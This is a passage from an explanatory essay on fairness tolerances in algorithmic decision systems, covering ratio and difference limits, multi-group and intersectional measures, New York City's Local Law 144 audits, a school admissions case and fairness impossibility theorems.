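The problem affects standard definitions too. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which are 0.80 and 0.76 in the running example, a ratio of 0.95. Yeh and colleagues state the same criterion using false negative rates, the share of deserving applicants the system misses. Those are 0.20 and 0.24, a ratio of 0.83. Under a 10% ratio tolerance, the system passes the first version and fails the second, although both describe the same decisions.

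The odds ratio, which the test maker ETS uses for its questions, avoids this. In the running example, the odds of selection are 1.44 times as high in A as in B, and the odds of rejection are 1.44 times as high in B as in A. But few people find odds intuitive, so a regulator who wants the public to understand a limit should probably require the difference and the ratio, and say which outcome the ratio is for.

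### The largest of many gaps

Comparing more than two groups requires reducing their rates to one number before applying a tolerance. That number is usually the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which tends to grow by chance as the number of groups increases.

Suppose a system selects people from ten groups of 100, and everyone has the same 50% chance. Each group's observed rate has a standard error of five points. The highest of the ten rates will on average be about 15 points above the lowest, so this equal system would fail a five-point limit almost every time. It would usually fail an 80% ratio limit as well, since rates of about 58% and 42% have a ratio of 0.73. Dividing the same 1,000 people into two equal groups would reduce the expected gap to 2.5 points, while dividing them into 40 would increase it to about 43 points.

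Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of the gaps between groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance. In simulations with 5,000 people and between five and 150 groups, all six overstated the true disparity. This can mislead a designer who compares a model's disparities across 15 age groups with its disparities across 40 languages, because the model will tend to look less fair by language even when the true variation is the same.

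For the variance, the size of the error is known:

expected variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

So the auditor can estimate each group's squared standard error, average them, and subtract that average from the observed variance. In the example with ten equal groups, the observed variance and the correction both average 25 squared points, which leaves the correct answer of zero. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero.

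They found that putting an interval around the estimate requires a second correction. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the records and recalculates the variance each time. Each new sample adds chance variation on top of what is already in the data, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much. In four simulated settings with 100 groups, intervals that should have contained the true variance 95% of the time did so at most 15% of the time with no correction, at most 68% with one, and at least 93% with both.

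Lum and colleagues then trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 in US census records from 1994. Without the corrections, the model's true positive rate appeared to vary across racial groups and across age groups, and the intervals for that variation excluded zero. The corrected intervals included zero. Some of the groups were tiny, with the oldest age group making up 0.1% of the test data.

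The corrected variance is better for judging whether groups differ, but it is a poor basis for a tolerance. If five groups have a rate of 45.5% and five have 54.5%, the variance is 22.5 squared points. It is the same if nine groups have 50% and one has 35%. But the largest gap is nine points in the first case and 15 in the second, where a single group bears nearly all of the disadvantage. An auditor could use the variance to check that the differences are real and then look at the groups one by one.

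### A ratio limit for every combined group

When an auditor combines attributes such as race and gender, the number of small groups grows. A definition called subgroup fairness gives small groups less weight by multiplying the difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Suppose a system selects 80% of one group and 10% of another. If the second group is half the population, its weighted gap is 17.5 points. If it is 1%, the weighted gap is 0.7 points, and the system passes a one-point limit.

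Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this discounts the people whom discrimination often affects most. Their alternative, differential fairness, ignores group size. It requires that for every outcome *y* and every pair of combined groups *s* and *t*,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(*y* | *s*) / Pr(*y* | *t*) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0.2231, e^(−ε) is 0.8, so the rate for any group, such as Black women, must be at least 80% of the rate for any other group, such as white men. A system that meets this limit for every combination of race and gender also meets it for race alone and gender alone, because the rate for all women, for example, is an average of the rates for women of each race.

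This definition is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it covers every outcome, including refusals as well as selections. Foulds and colleagues illustrate the definition with admissions to an imaginary university. The ratios below follow from their counts.

| Comparison | Ratio of admission rates | Ratio of refusal rates | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Two races | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
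| Four combined groups | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

Both gender and race pass an 80% limit when only admission rates are compared. Both fail under differential fairness, which also compares refusal rates. These are 22% for one gender and 17.4% for the other, and they differ much more between the two races. Including every outcome removes the need to choose which one to compare, but the result then always depends on the rarer outcome. If a university admits nearly everyone, a few refusals will determine whether it passes.

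*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the same limit to true and false positive rates. Estimating these rates takes even more data, and *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that data are already too sparse to measure differential fairness well when the combined groups are small. A group of 12 people with no refusals would make ε infinite. Foulds and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small constant to every count, which makes the result for a small group depend partly on the constant.

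They also trained a model on the 1994 census records with a target ε of 0.2231. Measured on the model's probabilities, ε was 0.38, already over the target. Measured on its yes-or-no predictions, ε was 1.68, which means that one group's chance of some outcome was more than five times another's. An ordinary model reached 2.12. Publishing only the first figure would make the model look far closer to the 80% rule than its decisions were.

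Another approach is to tolerate some exceptions. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Molina and Loiseau call a system fair if the expected number of people who face discrimination greater than ε is below a fraction δ of the population. With 100,000 people and δ = 0.01, that allows up to 1,000 exceptions. This makes the limit less sensitive to a few tiny groups, but all the exceptions could belong to one such group, so the objection to subgroup fairness applies here too.

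### Compared with whom

An auditor also has to choose what to compare each group with. The four-fifths rule uses the group with the highest rate. With many groups this comparison is noisy, because the highest rate is probably high partly by luck. The auditor can instead compare each group with the overall average. In the example with ten equal groups, the largest gap would then be about nine points, compared with 15 between the highest group and the lowest. But a large group pulls the average towards its own rate, which makes its gap look smaller.

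A case now before the US Supreme Court depends on two other comparisons. Montgomery County, Maryland, runs selective programs at four middle schools. In 2017 it began changing how it chose students after a consultant reported that Black and Hispanic students were underrepresented. A group of parents, the Association for Education Fairness, sued in 2020, arguing that the county meant to reduce the number of Asian American students. During the pandemic the county dropped an in-person exam and switched to a lottery among students with good grades and test scores. The parents then challenged the lottery.

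In 2021 the trial judge compared the new policy with the old one, found that Asian American students' acceptance rates had dropped, and let the first version of the case proceed. In 2022 she compared Asian American students' share of those admitted under the lottery with their share of applicants. By that measure they were overrepresented at all four schools, and she dismissed the case. The figures below come from her opinion, reprinted in Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026). Each cell gives the figure for the last year of the old policy, then the figure for the first year of the lottery.

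| School | Asian American share of applicants | Share of admitted students | Admitted share / applicant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 21.9%, 16.5% | 44.4%, 29.3% | 2.03, 1.78 |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | 21.9%, 16.5% | 24.3%, 32.0% | 1.11, 1.94 |
| Takoma Park | 16.1%, 13.2% | 35.4%, 20.8% | 2.20, 1.58 |
| Eastern | 16.1%, 13.2% | 23.9%, 22.3% | 1.48, 1.69 |

Asian American students' share fell by about 15 points at two schools from the year before, but they did well at all four compared with the applicant pool. Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) reports that their share rose at two of the four schools. The judge's figures show an increase at only one. At Eastern, however, their share fell by less than their share of applicants did, so the group did better relative to the pool at two schools.

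The verdict also depends on which students are in the pool. The county screens every fifth grader, so "applicants" here means all of them. If the judge had counted only the students who qualified for the lottery, any gap between groups would have been due to chance, because the draw is random. Any disadvantage would come from the rules for qualifying. Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that those rules cause the harm. The county ranks students against others from schools with similar poverty levels. According to the petition, a student at one of the lowest-poverty schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, had to reach the 93rd percentile of the district in math, but a student at one of the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. Comparing students with equal scores would therefore show a large gap between schools.

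Each side has a good objection to the other's comparison. In an earlier case about a Virginia high school, Judge Toby Heytens argued that comparing a new policy with the old one treats the old results as a minimum, which would make it very hard to change a policy that had disadvantaged some group. The parents reply that comparing results with the applicant pool would let a government "set specific racial targets, hit them," and never have to justify its motives.

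The Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in February 2026 because its decision in the Virginia case required the applicant-pool comparison. The parents say the First Circuit follows a similar rule and the Second and Third do not. In March 2026 a judge in Boston went further and required a group's share to fall below its share of the city's school-age population. The county denies that the appeals courts disagree. It also points out that the trial judge found no plausible allegation of discriminatory intent, so the parents would lose under any comparison.

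On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The justices will consider whether a group that claims a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). This is a constitutional claim about intent, not a disparate impact claim under Title VII. The Court could decide it without choosing a comparison. If the justices rule that the group need not show this harm, the figures would still be evidence, but a court could no longer dismiss a case on them alone.

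A firm that replaces one model with another can also choose which comparison to report. If the gap between groups was 15 points under the old model and is nine points under the new one, the firm can truthfully report either that the new model narrowed the gap or that it fails a five-point limit. A reader who sees only the first result learns that the change helped, but not whether the remaining gap is within the limit.

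### Tables, single numbers and pass marks

A full table by group leaves these choices to the reader, but it is hard to read with dozens of groups and several models to compare. Software therefore tends to return one number, which can leave out a lot. For example, Fairlearn's guide uses demonstration data on 18 people in three groups, and the toolkit reports the demographic parity gap as either a difference of 0.25 or a ratio of 0.67.

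On the same data, the toolkit reports an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible value. This value comes from the results for three people. The model selected the two people in one group who should have been rejected, and correctly rejected the only such person in another group. Readers can't tell from the number alone how few people it is based on, which groups are involved, or whether the gap is in true or false positive rates.

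A pass or fail label leaves out even more, because ratios of 0.81 and 1.00 both pass an 80% threshold. Fairlearn's guide warns that passing can also give a firm unjustified confidence that it is safe from lawsuits.

### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish ratios between groups' selection rates but sets no minimum. An employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the software every year and post a summary of the results. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the summary gives the number of applicants, the selection rate and the "impact ratio", which is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than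 2% of the data, but must still report its size and selection rate.

This format is better than a single worst gap because readers can see which group is behind and how many people the figure is based on. Leaving out a pass mark also avoids giving official approval to 0.80, although readers can still apply that limit themselves and developers can still build a model to meet it.

The rule is weaker for software that scores applicants instead of selecting them, because the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Then 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews 6% of one group and 4% of the other, a ratio of 0.66. The employer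 would still publish the ratio of 0.85, which doesn't describe its interview decisions.

The larger problem is that few employers publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. Employers decide for themselves whether their software substantially assists a decision, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. An employer with a low ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios are probably higher than those of employers that don't publish.

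The city has done little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### A report on the running example

A useful report would let readers apply their own limit and see how certain the result is. For the running example, it would begin with each group's counts and rates, as in the table that introduced the example. The next table compares the groups, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The last column gives the ratio for the opposite outcome: rejections, missed candidates, correct rejections and failures among those selected.

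| Measure | A minus B (points) | B divided by A | Opposite outcome, lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 9.0 (5.3 to 12.7) | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | 0.83 |
| True positive rate | 4.0 (−0.1 to 8.1) | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) | 0.83 |
| False positive rate | 2.0 (−2.3 to 6.3) | 0.90 (0.72 to 1.13) | 0.98 |
| Correct share of selections | 4.9 (1.0 to 8.7) | 0.94 (0.90 to 0.99) | 0.75 |

The interval for selection rates confirms the earlier finding that the system exceeds a five-point limit. The result under an 80% ratio limit is inconclusive because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.78 to 0.90, but software that checked only the estimate of 0.84 would report a pass. The last row would probably surprise an employer who had seen only the ratio of 0.94, because it shows that people selected from B fail about a third more often than those selected from A.

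The report should also give the dates of the decisions, how the firm defined success, how many applicants did not state their group, and the same figures for any system this one replaced. A real lender rarely learns how rejected applicants would have fared, so it could complete only the first and last rows. It should leave the other two blank rather than guess.

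## Whether tolerances reconcile conflicting fairness criteria

When base rates differ, a system that treats two groups equally by one measure usually treats them unequally by another. The dispute over COMPAS made this widely known. ProPublica pointed to unequal false positive rates, while Northpointe pointed to predictive parity. Both were right about the data, and researchers soon proved that almost no imperfect system could achieve exact equality on both measures. But neither side needs exact equality, so a tolerance might settle the dispute.

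### Why three measures can't all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to one equation. In a group with base rate *p*, the people a system selects correctly make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and those it selects wrongly make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Dividing the second share by the first gives the number of failures per success among the people selected. If PPV is the share of selections who succeed, that number is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

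FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A in the running example, this is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.80, or 0.20.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds that a member of the group would succeed, differs whenever base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion. With base rates of 0.60 and 0.50, the odds are 1.5 and 1, so one group's false positive rate must be 1.5 times the other's. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the ratio of their false positive rates would have to be about 1.6.

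*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out one notable exception besides equal base rates, which is a system that makes no false positives. Suppose a cautious lender accepts, in each group, one in ten of the people who would repay and nobody who would default. Its false positive rate is zero and its PPV is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies all three criteria exactly, even though it turns away 90% of borrowers who would repay.

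### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that produce probabilities. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 succeed. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who would succeed, and also among people who would fail.

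Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If *y* is the average score of those who would succeed and *x* the average of those who would fail, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to

*x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *y* is 0.8 in both groups of the running example. Then *x* is 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B, so A's weaker applicants look better than B's. That gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (*y* is 1 and *x* is 0).

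Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates are within *f*(ε) of each other or *y* is at least 1 − *f*(ε) in both groups, where

*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε shrinks to zero, so does *f*(ε), which recovers the exact theorem, but *f*(ε) shrinks more slowly than ε. A tolerance of 0.1% gives 0.03, 1% gives about 0.10, and 5% gives 0.32. At 5%, the theorem rules out a system only if the base rates differ by more than 32 percentage points and *y* is below 0.68 in at least one group. The theorem therefore rules out little at the tolerances regulators and researchers usually discuss, but it doesn't show that a system meeting those tolerances exists.

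### Keeping calibration and one error rate

An early attempt at compromise dropped one of the conditions instead of loosening all three. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, proved that imperfect calibrated scores can equalize at most one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two kinds, between groups. If nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the best method is to make the other group's predictions worse by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with that group's base rate.

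Suppose people who would succeed have an average score of 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B, while people who would fail average 0.3 in both. To lower A's 0.8 to 0.7, the system has to give half of A's members a score of 0.6, regardless of their records. This also raises the average for A's members who would fail to 0.45. The 10-point gap between those who would succeed is gone, but there is now a 15-point gap between those who would fail, and nobody in B is better off.

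Pleiss and colleagues also found, when predicting incomes, that equalizing false negatives between men and women widened the gap in false positives. The method did little harm on heart disease data, because the two age groups were already nearly equal on the weighted measure. On COMPAS, it could not equalize false positives. Black defendants who did not reoffend had such high average scores that white defendants' scores could not match them, even if every white defendant was given the white base rate as a score. The paper advises practitioners to consider choosing one goal rather than a relaxed version of both.

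According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) avoid part of this conflict by keeping the scores calibrated and requiring equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. But Chouldechova's equation implies that when base rates differ, those decisions still can't satisfy predictive parity unless they produce no false positives.

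### What a few points of slack buy

In the running example, the groups differ by 2 points in false positive rate, 4 in false negative rate and 4.9 in the share of selections that are correct, all within a five-point tolerance. So a tolerance can reconcile the three criteria when base rates are ten points apart. But the 90% intervals given earlier all extend past five points, so an employer that had to prove compliance could not do so.

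The further apart the base rates are, the larger the gap the tolerance has to cover. The table below holds A's base rate at 0.60 and both its error rates at 0.20, which gives a correct share of 85.7%. In the second column, B has the same error rates as A. In the third, both of B's error rates are five points lower, the most the tolerance allows, which raises B's correct share.

| B's base rate | Gap in correct share, equal error rates | Gap in correct share, B's error rates 5 points lower |
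|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.40 | 13.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 0.30 | 22.6 points | 14.9 points |

With a base rate of 0.30 in B, allowing the error rates to differ by five points still leaves a gap about three times the limit. The third column also applies only if the system predicts better for B than for A, which a designer can't simply choose to make happen.

More accurate predictions narrow all of these gaps. If both error rates were 0.05 in both groups, the gap in the last row would fall from 22.6 points to 7.5, but people selected from B would still fail about three times as often as those selected from A.

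### Counting the possibilities

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2022), the best-known case for optimism, Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that practitioners rarely want exact equality, which is what the impossibility theorem rules out. To find out how much room a margin creates, they had a program try every combination of whole percentages for the two groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and correct shares. It kept those for which Chouldechova's equation held in both groups and no gap exceeded the margin.

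With no margin, the program found 3,640 combinations across all pairs of base rates, all with equal base rates. With a ten-point margin, it found 199,314. With a five-point margin, combinations were plentiful when base rates were less than 20 points apart. They were most plentiful near 50%, so base rates of 0.40 and 0.50 allowed more combinations than 0.10 and 0.20. A likely reason, based on the equation, is that the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second, although both pairs are ten points apart.

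Bell and colleagues call these combinations feasible models, but each one is only a set of mutually consistent numbers. Many describe systems nobody would use. The program found 10,007 combinations with correct shares of 75% or more, but it also found 7,554 with correct shares below 25%, which is worse than a lottery if half of all applicants would succeed. The count also doesn't show whether anyone could build the better systems from the available data.

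Their formula for a related set of measures has the same limitation. It replaces the correct share of selections with overall accuracy, and gives the fraction of all possible pairs of error rates that fit within a margin γ when base rates are *d* apart:

4γ/*d* − 4γ²/*d*².

With a five-point margin, this share is 100% when base rates are ten points apart and 75% when they are 20 points apart, but half of all possible pairs are no better than chance. For smaller differences in base rates, every pair fits and the formula no longer applies. Accuracy is also easier to reconcile with error rates than predictive parity is. In the last row of the table, equal error rates of 0.20 make the system 80% accurate for both groups, yet the shares of positive predictions that are correct differ by 22.6 points. However, *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) gives an example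 in which two groups have identical error rates but accuracy is lower for the group with the lower base rate.

### Fair selections made in hindsight

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in real data: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes survey and US census records from New York. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each one, a program selected a fixed share of the people, at least 30% of them wrongly, and tried to satisfy all three criteria without adding more mistakes.

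It succeeded at every share they tried in 15 of the 32 cases, at some shares in 14 and at none in three. One failure involved German exam results for rural and urban students, with base rates of 27% and 9%. The program did better with commuting times by race, where base rates differed slightly more, from 49% to 69%, but were closer to 50%.

The program had access to everyone's outcome when it made its selections, so the experiment has the same hindsight problem as the search for less discriminatory alternatives. It shows that fair selections exist, but it doesn't show that a model could find them in advance. The margin was also looser than the five points in the theoretical analysis. The program accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so if the reference group's correct share is 70%, another group's could be as low as 56%.

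The ratio limit also restricted the program far less when it selected few people. In the diabetes survey, 173 of 192 women and 147 of 328 men were at risk. With this 45-point difference in base rates, the program found solutions only when it selected 5% to 10% of patients. The following selection of 39 patients would pass all three limits.

| | Women | Men | Ratio, lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
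| At-risk patients selected | 4 of 173 | 23 of 147 | 0.15 |
| False negative rate | 97.7% | 84.4% | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 5.3% (1 of 19) | 6.1% (11 of 181) | 0.87 |
| Correct share of selections | 80% | 68% | 0.85 |

At-risk men are nearly seven times as likely as at-risk women to get help, yet the false negative rates look similar because the system misses almost everyone at risk. Bell and colleagues conclude that tight limits on how many people a program can serve may make fairness easier to achieve. Their reasoning is partly sound, since a good model's top choices are its most reliable. But part of the effect may arise because the fairness test gets easier to pass as the program gets smaller.

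The researchers say they don't know how well a five-point margin and base-rate differences of 10 to 20 points will generalize, or what exactly counts as a "small" margin. They expected a narrower range of solutions for combined groups, such as Black women, because their base rates differ more. In two of the five census tasks, however, the program found solutions over a wider range for race and sex together than for race alone. The results may therefore depend partly on the program's approximations or on which group it used as the reference.

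They also leave open how to find a fair model. They point to one algorithm, by Hsu and colleagues, that tries to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their own method's guarantees become vacuous if a designer asks for contradictory definitions.

### What later work adds

Later papers have extended the argument more than they have tested it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) endorses the optimistic conclusion and attributes it to experiments on 18 real-world data sets. It appears to be referring to the study by Bell and colleagues, which used five data sets.

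*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair, so a system within five points on three measures could still be unfair by a fourth. It also finds that approximate fairness is possible where exact fairness is not, but that designers have to trade it against predictive power.

Base rates may not be fixed. The endogenous-behavior paper shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold when people change their behavior in response to the rule, even if the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's equation still applies, so unless the system makes no false positives, people's responses must have brought the base rates together. A lender that made repayment easier for B might achieve something similar.

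Editing the records to equalize base rates can leave a disparity that the usual measures miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until base rates were equal. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies.

### Where the small gaps fall

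Several small gaps can all disadvantage the same group. Suppose a system predicts equally well for A and B, and B has the lower base rate. If the cutoffs give both groups the same error rates, people selected from B fail more often. To narrow that gap, the designer has to set a stricter cutoff for B, which rejects more of B's deserving applicants. In the running example, B's deserving applicants are less likely to be selected, and people selected from B are also more likely to fail. Each of these gaps is under five points, but the selection rates are nine points apart.

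A designer could address this by adding a limit on the selection-rate gap or calculating the combined effect on each group's utility. Better data on B would narrow the gaps without a stricter cutoff. Even then, the tolerance would apply only to whole groups. An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), warns that equal overall error rates can hide differences among defendants with similar criminal records.

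A small difference between two rates can also be a large ratio. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.60 and 0.30. A cautious system selects 300 of the 600 people in A who would succeed and 20 of the 400 who would fail. In B it selects 150 of 300 and 10 of 700. Both groups have the same true positive rate and the same share of correct selections, while their false positive rates are 5% and 1.4%. The system therefore meets a five-point limit on all three measures, even though the base rates are 30 points apart. But if selection meant detention before trial, a harmless member of A would be 3.5 times as likely to be detained as a harmless member of B. A still more cautious system could shrink the difference between the false positive rates, but their ratio would stay at 3.5 as long as the other two measures were equal across the groups.

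Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments because they anticipated this objection. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also states its impossibility results in terms of the ratio between groups' risks.

The systems that fit within a tolerance may also be less accurate. ProPublica's counts allow a rough test. If a court removed the high-risk label at random from 750 of the 2,174 Black defendants who had it, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 21 points to just under six, and the gap in false negative rates from 20 to about five. The gap in the label's reliability (predictive parity) would stay at about four. All three gaps would then fit within a six-point tolerance, which would settle the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe. But about 470 of the 750 went on to reoffend, so the court would make roughly 190 more mistakes overall. Raising the cutoff for Black defendants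 instead would add fewer mistakes, but it would also make their remaining labels more reliable and so widen the gap in predictive parity.

Defenders of the optimistic view can reasonably cite Rodolfa and colleagues, whose work Bell and colleagues also cite. They equalized false negative rates in four public-policy problems without lowering the share of selections that were correct. Exact equality can also reduce accuracy more than a tolerance would. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* notes that strict equalized odds may hold every group but one below the accuracy it could otherwise have. These points support using tolerances, but Rodolfa and colleagues equalized only one error rate, so their result doesn't show that all three criteria can be met together without losing accuracy.

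### Rules that don't say which measure gives way

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators have avoided this choice. In official documents, regulators promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without saying which should take priority when they conflict, yet they show "little tolerance for fairness flaws" of any kind. A developer who has made every improvement that has no downside can still be criticized for the system's results on whichever measure is worst.

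Bambauer and Zarsky's main example is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. It criticizes a lender for quoting higher prices to graduates of a historically Black university. The underlying study compared three fictional applicants, from Howard University, New Mexico State University and New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the price difference is enough to show bias, or whether Black borrowers must also default less often than white borrowers on the same terms. The first test resembles demographic parity and the second predictive parity, and the Blueprint doesn't choose between them. Bambauer and Zarsky find the same pattern in a medical review that criticized one set of heart-risk scores for steering Black patients towards lower-risk treatment and another for steering them towards higher-risk treatment.

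Under one proposal, until the law sets priorities, a system would count as "fair enough" if its developer weighed the conflicts conscientiously and left no needless flaw. This protects developers from contradictory demands. It also lets them choose which group bears the remaining errors, and a well-documented 20-point gap could pass as easily as a two-point gap.

A rule with stated tolerances would give developers the same protection without leaving them that choice. As with the four-fifths rule, firms would know the limits in advance, and anyone could use Chouldechova's equation to check whether the limits were compatible. A lender with error rates near 20% can keep the gaps between groups within five points on all three measures if the base rates are 0.60 and 0.50, but not if they are 0.60 and 0.30. In the second case, the regulator would have to demand better predictions, accept much more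 cautious lending or loosen one of the limits.

Deciding which limit to loosen means deciding whose interests come first. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker and equal error rates to applicants. In criminal justice, Bambauer and Zarsky add the interests of possible victims, who have more to fear from a false negative than from a false positive. They also suggest making the consequences increase more gradually with the score. A court could release defendants with low scores, set bail or electronic monitoring for those in the middle, and detain only those with scores of 9 or 10. The error rates might still differ by race, but far fewer of the errors would put someone in jail.
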